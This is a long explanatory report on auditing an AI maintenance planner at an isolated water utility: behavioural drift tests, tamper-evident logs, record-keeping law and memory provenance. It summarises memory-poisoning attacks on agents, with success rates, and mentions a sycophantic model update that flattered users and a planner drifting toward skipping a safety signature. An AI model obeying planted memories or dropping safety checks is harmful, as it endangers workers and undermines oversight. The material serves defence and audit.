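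In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one of two respectable values, such as independence or security, while a simulated user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one for ten turns. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, whichever matched the model's original leaning usually prevailed. Some effects that looked strong at first had faded or reversed by the end. The models were fairly small, but the result suggests that a few weeks of staff complaints won't necessarily overturn a leaning acquired in training. Staff may need very little effort to push a system the way it already leans.

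Values were measured with a probe, a small statistical model trained to recognise values from a model's activations. At turn t, the reading A(t) is the score for one value minus the score for its opposite. Each conversation was summarised by the average of these readings and by the net drift, which is the last reading minus the first. If three readings are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2, the net drift is zero, but the average of 0.47 shows that the reading rose in between. A test run only at the start and end of a shift could miss an hour in which the planner gave different advice.

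### When ratings reach the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a version of GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

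OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and most users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

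ChatGPT is a connected product with a vast number of users, but a sealed site with a dozen users could make the same mistake. If the night shift's ratings have trained the planner to leave out reminders about signatures, the night shift will probably say the new version is better when the company asks. User satisfaction is a poor test of a change that those users' own preferences produced. The safety office should write a test of the signature rule before training starts, and the company should not use the new weights until they pass it.

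### A before-and-after test with an untouched copy

The water company can combine the best parts of these experiments. It needs the untouched copy of the planner from installation day and a fixed set of test items that operators don't see. The set might contain:

- 20 everyday requests, to compare style
- 20 questions of opinion, each in three wordings
- 40 tasks on working rules, in a simulated control system where no real valve moves
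- 40 tasks that set speed against caution, spread over valves, chemicals, rotas and a few subjects that nobody at the site discusses with the planner

Some of the tasks should be ones the planner ought to carry out without asking. Otherwise a planner that asked permission for everything would get full marks. The tasks should read like an ordinary night's requests, because models are getting better at recognising tests. Testers should also use several accounts, in case the planner treats its regular users differently.

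The company runs the whole set on installation day. Six months later, it runs the set again on a copy of the working planner and on the untouched one. Both get five runs per item, a fresh conversation for each run, and the same clock setting and tools. The tester restores each copy after every run, and whoever marks the results shouldn't know which copy produced them.

Suppose the 40 tasks on working rules all require a second signature and each is run five times, for 200 runs. On installation day, the planner asks for the signature in 188 runs, or 94%. Six months later, the untouched copy asks in 186, or 93%, and the working planner in 164, or 82%. The one-point fall in the untouched copy is ordinary variation, and the result that matters is the 11-point gap between the two copies. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about six points either way. Runs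 of the same task tend to come out alike, so the true margin is wider, and adding new tasks would narrow it more than repeating old ones.

Approved documents or software updates could also cause a gap. Testing a third copy that gets those but no conversation would show whether they do. A fourth copy could carry as many dull notes as the planner has real ones, as in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, to show the effect of having notes at all.

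The company should test the planner on some of the items in the middle of long conversations, and those tests need a similar check for the effect of length. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes such a check. Its models scored 0.778 on tasks given in a single message and 0.469 when the user's intentions changed during a long dialogue. They scored 0.734 in a control dialogue with the same number of turns, in which the user stated the final request at the start and afterwards only confirmed that nothing had changed. Most of the drop therefore came from what the user said rather than from the number of turns. The water company could replay a real night-shift conversation to one copy of the planner and an equally long conversation about only pump schedules to another.

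The company then has to compare the results with its list of approved rule changes. If the safety office dropped the second signature for small valves in May, the planner should have stopped asking for it on those valves. Any change that isn't on the list needs an explanation, even if it looks like an improvement. The pattern across the items helps to classify the change. A planner that skips signatures only on valve orders probably has a new working rule, while one that has also become hastier with chemicals and rotas may have a new set of priorities.

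This design draws on laboratory experiments and connected products, and there appears to be no published trial of it at a sealed site. It will also miss rare failures. If the planner now skips a required signature once in every 1,000 orders, there is about an 82% chance that 200 runs will include no skipped signature. The company should spend most of its runs on the few rules where a single failure could hurt someone, and accept a less precise estimate for the jokes.

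## Recording conversations and finding the unrecorded ones

The before-and-after test can show that the water company's planner now skips the second signature more often than its untouched copy does, but not which conversations led to the change. To identify those conversations, the company needs a log that the software wrote as they happened, and a reasonable estimate of how many conversations are missing from it.

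A chat history is a poor substitute. Chat programs keep one so that users can scroll back, and many let users delete it. It also tends to leave out whatever the software gave the model without displaying it. A useful log entry for the night operator's message would hold:

- the speaker's name and the terminal
- the time, from a clock that all the site's machines share
- the full text of the message and the reply, with the audio if the operator spoke
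- the versions of the model and the system prompt
- the notes and search results that the software gave the model
- any line that the software saved to memory afterwards

Audio can settle arguments that a transcript can't, such as whether the operator said "fifteen" or "fifty". The last two items connect one shift to another. If the day shift gets a schedule with no reminder about signatures, their own messages won't explain it, because they never mentioned signatures. But the entry will list the notes that the planner read, including the line "staff find the two-signature rule unnecessary". An investigator can then look up the writeback, the moment at which the software saved that line, and find the night operator's message. (A provenance label on the line itself can carry the same link.)

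The speaker's name is often the least reliable item in the record. If everyone on the night shift uses one login, the log can record only "night account", and an investigator has to question everyone who was on duty. Individual logins mostly solve this, but the log will still name the wrong person when an operator types on a colleague's behalf.

### Where to record

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
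|---|---|---|
| User's screen | Everything the operator typed and saw, even a sentence they deleted before sending | Notes and instructions that the software adds out of sight; terminals without the recorder |
| Gateway, a program that passes messages from all the terminals to the model | Each message and reply, with the account and time | Anything that reaches the server another way, such as through a maintenance console; notes that the server adds later |
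| Model server | The exact text that went into the model, including notes and system prompt, and the model version | Who sent the message, if the gateway passes everything on under one account; the audio behind a transcript; memory files that someone edits by hand |

Most sites would do best with logs at both the gateway and the server. The gateway can give each message a number that the server copies into its own entry, so an auditor can match the sender with the text the model received. Screen recording adds the least, since a sentence that the operator deleted before sending never reached the model, and it also collects the most private material.

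Two logs also make it easy to check for requests that bypassed the gateway. If the server handled 310 requests on Tuesday and the gateway passed on only 298, the other 12 came by another route. They may be an engineer's tests from the console or a scheduled job, but somebody can now ask about them.

If an administrator opens the notes file in a text editor and adds a line, neither log will show it, because no message went to the model. The operating system's record of console commands may show it. Comparing the memory files and the system prompt with the previous day's copies every night is more dependable, because it reveals any edit that is still there, however it was made.

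If the log and the chat history are the same database, deleting a session also removes it from the log. The software should copy each message to a separate log as it arrives, so that a user who clears the history clears only their own view. Speech is harder to log because many voice systems turn sound into text and discard the recording, and the text may not show who spoke or whether they were talking to the machine. A supervisor's remark to a colleague across the room could appear in the log as an instruction to the planner.

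### Making later edits visible

Anyone with control of a log can change it, and on a small site that may be the same administrator who runs the planner. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets somebody else notice. The usual method relies on a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

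h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry in the log, H is the hash function and h(n) is the fingerprint that the software stores beside the entry. If an administrator removes a sentence from entry 412, the text no longer matches h(412). Replacing h(412) creates a mismatch at entry 413, replacing h(413) creates one at entry 414, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator could recompute every fingerprint from 412 onwards in well under a second, so the company has to keep copies of some fingerprints out of the administrator's reach. For example, the shift supervisor could copy the latest one into the paper handover book each morning, and an auditor could later check the book against the log. The chain protects only entries that the software wrote, so all the fingerprints will still match if a conversation never reached the log.

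The US standards institute NIST lists other protections for logs in its catalogue of security controls. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces that part of the catalogue. The protections include storage that the hardware prevents anyone from overwriting, a log kept on a physically separate machine or under a different operating system, and a rule that two people must approve any deletion. The catalogue also limits who may manage the logging and offers read-only access for a named group. At the water company, the safety office could hold the log, with the planner's administrator unable to alter it. The planner shouldn't be able to read it.

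The catalogue also covers logging failures. The basic control alerts a named person. A stricter option shuts the system down or limits what it can do. For example, the planner might keep displaying the last approved schedule but disable chat until logging works again.

### Why a federal record is not a security log

Even if an organisation has a legal duty to keep records, that duty may not cover the problem. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued to US government agencies on 21 August, states that an agency does not create federal records merely by using AI. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what people then do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it to colleagues or building it into an agency system.

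In the memo's example, an employee asks an AI system about possible topics for a white paper and turns on the product's "audit trail", a log of her questions and results, in case she needs it later. Then the focus of her assignment changes and she never uses the answers. Her questions are probably not federal records, because she kept them only for her own convenience, so the agency can throw them away without an approved schedule. The rule saves a great deal of storage. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May.

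If the night operator worked for a federal agency, the news about the inspection would probably become part of a record, since it shaped a schedule that the agency used. The complaint about signatures probably would not, because no person relied on it, though the planner may have. A records duty covers text that people put to official use, but a security log also has to cover text that only the software used. One of the memo's tests, whether material was "integrated into the agency's systems", might apply to the complaint if the planner saved it in its notes, but somebody would first have to discover it there.

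An agency may keep an audit trail of everything its staff do with an AI system without the trail being a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee. The duty to preserve the text can therefore begin only after someone becomes suspicious, when the user may already have switched off the audit trail or the agency may have deleted it. This isn't a fault in the memo, because the National Archives states that it sets no policy on security or AI governance, and leaves each agency mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record.

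The Army had already taken a broader view. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts, as official records. It also tells them to identify which parts of an interaction qualify as records and document their reasons, which is hard to reconcile with keeping everything. It lists feedback and adaptation among the things to capture. Both matter a good deal for a system that learns, and a typical chat log would omit them.

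### What security and AI rules require

NIST's controls are meant for security logs. At a minimum, each entry must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and who was involved. An entry reading "Message sent to planner, 02:14, terminal 3, delivered, night operator" would meet that requirement without recording what the operator typed. A further control requires additional information that the organisation defines, which the water company could specify as the full text, the model version and the memory that the planner read and wrote.

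The catalogue does have a control for content, called session audit, which lets authorised people record, view or hear what a user does. FedRAMP includes it in none of its three baselines, the sets of controls that cloud services must meet. According to NIST's explanatory note, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, session audits can slow a system down, so organisations turn them on in defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person. That suits a theft investigation, but it would not have caught the night-shift remark, because nobody had reason to suspect the night operator.

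Rules for classified US government systems go much further. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps agencies detect employees who might leak or sabotage, explains them in NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*. UAM is user activity monitoring, and CNSSD 504 is a directive from 2014. Every department and agency in the executive branch should be able to:

- record keystrokes
- collect the full content of applications, including chat
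- capture screens
- follow a document even after somebody renames or moves it
- attribute all of this to a specific user

An agency with these capabilities would have the night operator's exact words. But the monitoring is meant to detect threatening behaviour by staff, and the directive calls for analysis that can identify anomalies, which would not include a tired employee grumbling about paperwork. The five capabilities describe what a person did at a device and don't require a record of what the AI system saved afterwards, so an agency would have to combine the monitoring data with a log from the model server.

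Under the main logging rule of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The Act sets minimum log contents for certain biometric systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data other high-risk systems must record. It does require logs that help to identify a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change after the system goes on sale that affects whether it complies with the Act. Lines that staff conversation adds to a planner's memory could arguably amount to one, which would be a reason to log every writeback.

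The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The supplier has a matching duty, but it may never have the logs from a sealed site, so the organisation using the system could be solely responsible for keeping them.

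These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system that goes into service before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

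The water company's planner might never come under the rules. The Act lists safety components in the supply of water as high-risk, but the preamble to the July regulation excludes systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency. A planner that only proposes maintenance dates could be excluded, but one that checks for two signatures before a valve opens looks more like a safety component. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* sets out, and many of the best-known isolated systems are used only for those purposes.

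None of these rules would give the water company a complete record of what staff have told its planner. The company has to write its own list of what to log, and it could show that it meets NIST's basic requirement without having any transcripts.

### Estimating how many conversations are missing

Even a well-designed log will have gaps, and the company can't count the missing entries by reading the ones it has. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later calculate the total from the share of a second catch that has marks.

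Suppose the log for October holds 900 conversations. During the same month, an observer visits the control room and the other places where people use the planner, at times picked at random, and notes 100 conversations. The observer does this without looking at the log. Afterwards, somebody searches the log for those 100 and finds 80. The log therefore caught 80% of the conversations that the observer saw. If it caught the same share of the rest, then:

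total = logged × observed / found in both = 900 × 100 / 80 = 1,125

That leaves 225 conversations missing from the log. The observer saw 20 of them, so about 205 would have no record at all. With only 100 observations, chance alone could put the total between roughly 1,025 and 1,250, which means 125 to 350 missing conversations. If people talked to the planner equally often at all hours, the observer would need about 66 hours to see 100 conversations.

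For the estimate to be valid, the log and the observer have to cover the same period and count conversations in the same way. If the observer counts a chat that runs across a change of shift as one conversation and the software counts it as two, the estimate will be wrong. Automatic test messages also have to be removed from the 900, and the two lists have to be matched correctly. If four of the 20 "missing" conversations were in the log under the wrong time, the true match is 84 and the estimate falls to 1,071, with 171 missing instead of 225. This mistake is quite likely at a sealed site because it can't set its clocks from the internet.

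The assumption most likely to fail is that the observer is no more likely to see logged conversations than unlogged ones. Splitting the October figures by shift shows what can go wrong:

| Shift | Logged | Observed | Found in both | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 600 | 60 | 57 | 632 | 32 |
| Night | 300 | 40 | 23 | 522 | 222 |

The two estimates add up to about 1,153, close to the original 1,125, because the observer covered both shifts fairly evenly. But almost nine-tenths of the missing conversations happened at night, which could not be seen from the single figure. An observer who worked only the day shift would have found 95% of the observed conversations in the log, estimated a total of 947, and reported 47 missing.

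Errors of this kind usually make the log look more complete than it is, because conversations in busy, visible places are easier both to log and to observe. Staff who see an observer with a notebook may also avoid the unlogged console for an hour. The estimate also excludes conversations the observer has no chance of seeing, such as those in a locked server room. The company should treat 225 as a likely minimum and compare the result with the gap between its server and gateway counts. No estimate of this sort appears to have been published for an isolated AI system, so the company has no benchmark for judging whether 80% is good.

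The number also doesn't measure importance. The 225 missing conversations may be requests for pump schedules, or they may include every remark that mattered. The best clue is the 20 that the observer saw, and someone should find out why each is missing. If 15 took place at the maintenance console, the company knows to fix the recording there.

### Privacy, and talk that moves elsewhere

A log of everything staff type to a machine at night will contain things they would not want their manager to read, including personal details like those in the donated ChatGPT histories. In commentary reproduced by Open Security Architecture, NIST warns that an audit trail may reveal personal information "especially if the trail records inputs", and this log would record all of them. A manager might also want to use the log to find out which operators complain.

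Another practical objection is that staff who know the company keeps every word may take the same talk to a console, a test copy or a private phone. The company would then know less about what reaches the planner, despite having a tidier log. Nobody seems to have measured this at a sealed site. The Pentagon's Signal groups show that people who have an approved channel don't always use it, though convenience may have been the reason.

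The company can meet much of the privacy objection by limiting who reads the log. It could encrypt the text so that opening a conversation takes two people, one from the safety office and one chosen by the staff, and record each time they open one. Routine checks, such as comparing server and gateway counts, can be done without reading the text. Managers should not be given access to judge performance. Operators should be able to read their own entries, which would also let them correct transcription errors.

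Short retention helps too, but a fixed period works badly here. If the company deletes all text after 30 days, it can't explain a strange line found in the planner's notes after that. A better rule would tie retention to each conversation's effects. The company would keep a conversation's text for as long as any note, search index entry or set of weights it contributed to remained in use, and could delete other text after a few weeks. A company with a high-risk system in the EU should take legal advice first, because the six-month minimum for automatic logs has no clear exception for conversation text.

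Removing an entry from the chain of fingerprints would look like tampering, so the software can store the text elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the retention period ends, the software deletes the text and leaves the chain intact. But remarks are short and easy to guess, so a curious manager could compute the fingerprint of "this rule is stupid" and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should mix a long random number into each fingerprint and delete that number along with the text.

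Some conversations will still move to places where they aren't recorded, but the company can watch for this by repeating the completeness check after any change to the recording rules. If the share of observed conversations that appear in the log drops from 80% to 60% after managers gain access to the log, the new rule has probably made it less complete. Full recording is hardest to defend where a microphone picks up bystanders, and a push-to-talk button would remove most of that problem.

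### Who has to show that an unrecorded remark did no harm

Courts have long dealt with private remarks to people who are supposed to decide on a controlled set of information. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Gladden* (1966) concerned a murder trial in Oregon. A bailiff, the court officer who looked after the jury for eight days, told one juror on a public pavement that the defendant was a "wicked fellow" and guilty. He told another that if anything was wrong with a guilty verdict, the Supreme Court would correct it. Neither remark was officially recorded. Both came to light because the prisoner's wife later contacted jurors and invited some of them to her home.

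The state argued that no harm had resulted, because ten jurors testified they had heard nothing and Oregon allowed ten jurors to convict. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that the bailiff's official position carried great weight with the jury and that the defendant had a right to twelve impartial jurors. It also relied on a juror who testified that the remarks must have influenced her, adding "I didn't realize it at the time".

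Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that the same juror had at first denied any influence and badly wanted to undo the verdict. He thought the remarks trivial compared with an eight-day trial and 26 hours of deliberation. Quoting an earlier dissent, he called it impossible to keep a jury "completely sterilized" from outside factors. Both opinions had to rely on what people remembered, years after the trial, about what the bailiff had told them and how it had affected them.

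In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Remmer v. United States* (1954), somebody told a juror in a tax case that the juror could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The juror reported the remark to the judge, who told the prosecutors. The FBI investigated, the judge and prosecutors apparently decided that the remark was a joke, and the defendant learned of the matter from the newspapers after his conviction. The Court held that private contact with a juror about the case is presumed harmful unless it follows the court's known rules and the parties know about it. The government then has a heavy burden to show that the contact was harmless, at a hearing where the defendant can take part. The Court also objected to the investigation, since a juror should be able to work without anyone "looking over his shoulder".

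Helgason's *Opening Pandora's Jury Box* describes a split among US federal appeals courts over how much of this rule survives, with some believing that two later Supreme Court opinions ended the presumption. South Carolina's highest court still applied it in May 2026, when it overturned the well-known murder conviction of the former lawyer Alex Murdaugh and ordered a new trial because a court clerk had attacked his credibility in comments to jurors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Alex Murdaugh Murder Conviction Tossed on Clerk Interference* (2026), the court found that the state had failed to rebut the presumption of prejudice. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that the court also rejected the arguments that only a few jurors had heard the clerk and that the other evidence was overwhelming.

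The parallel with an AI system is loose, because a jury should decide only on what it hears in court, while a maintenance planner has to learn things from staff. The planner would be unusable if every unlogged remark were presumed to have done harm. But the limits in *Remmer* carry over well. The presumption there covers contact that is about the matter under decision and outside the known rules. For the planner, that would mean unlogged talk about a safety rule, or about a test while it is running. Such talk should weigh more heavily if the speaker has authority, as a supervisor or administrator does.

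The case for putting the burden on the company is also stronger than the case for putting it on the government was in 1954, because the company controls the log, the memory files and the untouched copy, and an injured worker has none of them. Suppose a valve accident follows a month in which the completeness check found that supervisors were using the unlogged console. The worker shouldn't have to prove what the supervisors typed. The company should have to search the planner's notes and run its signature tests on both the working planner and the untouched copy. If the working planner does worse, the company should have to find another explanation or accept that the unlogged talk may have caused the difference.

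## Tracing, admitting and removing what was learned from staff

An investigator who searches the planner's notes after a valve accident may find the line "staff find the two-signature rule unnecessary". The line doesn't show who complained, or whether it was one person or thirty, so the investigator needs its provenance record. The water company needs the same record to decide what the planner may save and to find every copy of something that should never have reached the planner.

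### A record for one remembered remark

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the consortium that maintains the web's technical rules, offers a general format for such records. It describes the history of anything in terms of three types of item:

- an entity, which is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a file or an idea
- an activity, which takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities
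- an agent, which bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program

In this notation, the history of the night operator's complaint might look like this:

```
entity(message-4127, [ ex:terminal="3" ])
entity(note-88, [ ex:kind="inferred" ])
activity(writeback-31, 2026-11-17T02:15:00, 2026-11-17T02:15:04)
agent(night-operator, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
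agent(planner-v4, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])

wasAttributedTo(message-4127, night-operator)
used(writeback-31, message-4127)
wasGeneratedBy(note-88, writeback-31)
wasAssociatedWith(writeback-31, planner-v4)
wasDerivedFrom(note-88, message-4127)
```

The upper block lists a message, a note, a four-second writeback, a person and a program, and the lower block shows how they are related. The operator wrote the message, the writeback used it to produce the note, the planner's software was responsible for the writeback, and the note derives from the message. An investigator starts at the note and follows the last line back to the message. If the operator was typing on a supervisor's instructions, another line, actedOnBehalfOf(night-operator, supervisor), would record that.

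The record uses only identifiers and does not quote the conversation, as in W3C's example for documents with restricted access. If a remark later turns out to contain a secret, a record that quoted it would be another copy to delete.

The company added the label "inferred" itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised ones. For example, "Inspection moved to Monday" is an extracted fact, while "Staff find the two-signature rule unnecessary" is an inference, and a poorly supported one because only one operator complained.

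A record is also of little use if somebody can change it without being noticed. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping provenance in a signed, append-only database. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The original data should carry one, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. The guidance also holds user feedback to the same security standards as training data, so the night shift's thumbs-down clicks would need as much care as a purchased dataset. Before each training run, the company should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.

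The guidance focuses mainly on attackers and web data, and its advice on retraining could backfire here. It treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a likely attack and a slow one as probable drift, meaning that the world has changed since the training data was collected. It lists regular retraining on the latest data as one remedy for drift. Six months of grumbling about signatures would also produce a slow change, and retraining on the latest conversations would make it worse.

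### Where the trail breaks

When the planner turns a message into a note, no person makes the revision, so no person can sign it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives the software its own key. The signature proves that the planner wrote the note, but the note may still summarize a bad source. In a scripted test without a live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack on a system's memory. Signatures combined with a record of the texts each note came from stopped all three.

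Deciding what counts as a parent is difficult. W3C notes that a painter may mix a colour and never apply it, in which case the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Software can record that the planner had 40 messages in its context when it wrote a summary, but not which of them mattered. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two rules. The "sound" rule counts everything in the context as a parent, so every note a message influenced is recorded as its descendant. The "attributed" rule keeps only the most likely parents, which in the paper's experiments were the three texts closest in meaning, and it can miss a text that supplied a detail. The company could store the full list for deletions and mark the most likely parents for investigators.

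Repeated summarising makes tracing harder. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes provenance as usually the first thing lost when software condenses memories, because one unsourced summary replaces many sourced conversations. Records of each note's parents help, but they can weaken with each rewriting. MemLineage weights each parent by its influence on the new note, and passes on a parent's warning label only if its weight is above a cut-off. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% with every further rewriting. With a cut-off of 0.3, the label would survive four rewritings but not the fifth, when the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A planner that condensed its notes once a week would reach that point in five weeks.

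Merging memories can also lose information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes two faults that developers found when they turned a research system into a product. The program that merged similar memories rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of cases that supported a memory. The first version of the program that counted those cases also counted a case twice if the language model listed it twice in a merge. In the planner, this double counting could turn one operator's complaint into two. The developers now run an automatic test that reports the total support before and after merging. If the language model leaves a memory out of the merge, the software carries it over word for word.

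*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a design in which a memory updated with new evidence inherits the source links of both the old version and the evidence. The software can also skip a fact that an existing memory already covers. The water company should still record the second speaker as a source, because otherwise deleting the first speaker's message might also delete a fact that somebody else had properly supplied.

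A message's influence is even harder to trace when the message is used for training. The record can show that message 4127 was among the 9,000 texts in October's training run, but not whether it affected the weights.

### What may pass writeback

It is usually easier to keep a line out of the notes than to trace it later. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built an admission gate for small devices such as robot controllers, which run a fixed language model locally and improve by saving lessons from past tasks. This is closer to a sealed site than most research, although the devices also exchange lessons over a wireless link. Each lesson gets a score:

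score = (value − λ × harm) / size

Value is an estimate of how much the lesson will help with future tasks, and size is its length in bytes. Harm is the sum of the risk that the lesson fits only one unusual case and the risk that its origin is doubtful. The origin risk depends on how often the lesson has reinforced itself across sessions, how much it resembles an instruction, and whether it came from outside, from another device or from the agent's own work. λ (lambda) sets how heavily harm counts against value. A device accepts another device's lesson only if the score is above a threshold.

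The researchers then planted malicious lessons that looked useful. In the main test, with four planted lessons, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept every lesson and never when it used the gate. Without the origin term, the attack succeeded close to 80% of the time across a range of attack sizes, while accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. A filter based only on usefulness lets such lessons in, because attackers design them to look helpful. On real hardware with two robot arms and a hub, the origin term cut the attack's success rate from 64% to about 3%. Attackers who could pass a lesson off as the agent's own work still succeeded 30% of the time with fifteen planted lessons, so labels of origin should come from software that the text can't influence.

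None of this would stop the night operator. The gate's list of origins has no entry for the people who run the system, and Ouyang and Hou put user prompts in their most trusted class. Trusting user prompts makes sense when the aim is to protect users from other people's text. But suppose a pump contractor says that small valves don't need a second signature. If the contractor emails this to the site and the planner reads it, MemLineage labels the text as external and blocks sensitive actions that rely on it. If the contractor mentions it over coffee and the operator types it in, the system treats the same claim as trusted. The operator means well, the user account is genuine and the signature is valid, so every check of origin succeeds.

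A gate for staff has to consider what people have the authority to decide, as well as who they are. The night operator is the best available source on a rattle in pump 4 and a second-hand source on the inspection date, but has no authority over signatures. The company could set its rules by subject:

- The planner saves an operator's own observations under the operator's name, with an expiry date.
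- It marks second-hand facts as unconfirmed until the responsible office has checked them.
- It holds anything that would add, loosen or drop a working rule for the office that owns the rule, even if a supervisor typed it.

Such rules probably matter most while a system is new. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read during their tasks. When about 50 sessions of harmless conversation came first, the instructions had less effect on later tasks in all five memory systems tested, though they still had some effect in four. The study tested deliberate attacks, but careless remarks may also sway a planner more easily when its memory is almost empty.

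### Checking every edit

A language model would probably have to sort remarks under such rules, and it would make mistakes. StateGuard, the defence Xu and colleagues propose for the assistant OpenClaw, gives an idea of how many. After each session, it compares the memory files with their previous versions and passes every changed passage to three other language models, which check for the three kinds of drift that the Harm Score counts. If at least two models flag a passage, StateGuard restores the old text.

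With GPT-5.4 running the assistant, this version of StateGuard wrongly flagged 59% of harmless edits and missed 4% of risky ones. If the water company's planner made 1,000 edits, 100 of them risky, then at the same rates StateGuard would wrongly flag 531 harmless edits and miss 4 risky ones.

| | Undone | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky edits | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Harmless edits | 531 | 369 | 900 |
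| Total | 627 | 373 | 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the 373 remaining edits are risky, compared with 10% at the start. But only 15% of the 627 edits that StateGuard undid were risky, and the harmless ones may include the moved inspection or a correction to a pump's service date. If only 10 of the 1,000 edits were risky, StateGuard would still undo about 584 harmless ones. Xu and colleagues also tried a filter that looks for unnatural wording. It flagged few harmless edits but missed 90% of the risky ones, which read like ordinary notes.

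Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. That would keep most of the useful edits, but here the user is the night operator, who would presumably confirm an edit saying the rule is a waste of time. Someone else should decide, preferably someone in the safety office. At 30 seconds each, reading 627 edits would take over five hours and reading all 1,000 would take a little over eight, so StateGuard would save about three hours but miss four edits. A small site may do better to have a person read everything. A large site probably can't, and should first measure the error rates on its own notes, using auditing models that run on its own machines.

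### Cleaning up after a spill

Some things will get through anyway. Suppose an operator asks the planner for a delivery slot and mentions the new alarm code for the chlorine store. This is spillage, since the planner has no authorisation to hold the code, and the quickest remedy is to change the code. Nobody can change a colleague's diagnosis, so the company also needs ways to remove information from the planner. It should pause writeback and training at once, so that no new copies appear, and then choose among these steps:

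| Step | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Close the conversation | The software saved nothing from it | A note, index entry or transcript contains the remark |
| Restore the memory files from an earlier copy | The copy is older than the remark | The search index, transcripts or backups still contain it |
| Delete the note or index entry, with everything derived from it | The provenance record lists every descendant | Other conversations repeat the information or imply it |
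| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | The company saved it before training on the remark | The next training run uses the same transcripts |
| Retrain without the remark | Nothing else in the training data carries the information | The planner repeated it in reports that are also in the data |
| Machine unlearning | A faint trace would do no harm | The remark is a secret and someone might probe the model for it |

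Closing the conversation matters even when the company has already deleted the note. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that after the stored record was deleted, the fact still appeared in the answers, summaries, plans and cache of an agent that was already at work. A full restart removes these traces, but the agent has to redo its work. With provenance records, the software could replay only the affected steps, recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

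If someone notices the spill the same day, the simplest repair is to restore the previous night's memory files. After three months, restoring a copy from before the spill would also erase three months of useful notes. If the only clean copy is nearly empty, restoring it may again leave the planner as easy to sway as a new one.

Deleting selectively keeps more of the notes, but it is easy to miss copies. Ameur and colleagues had language models write memories of long conversations that contained planted secrets, and then deleted the messages that disclosed them. With the largest model, an attacker who obtained all the files recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Copies can survive in summaries and extracted facts, in unused parts of the database, in the search index and in backups. When it deleted a memory, the note-storing product Mem0 even wrote the old text into a history table. (For drives that an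 organisation retires or reuses, NSA and its partners recommend secure erasure, such as overwriting all the data.)

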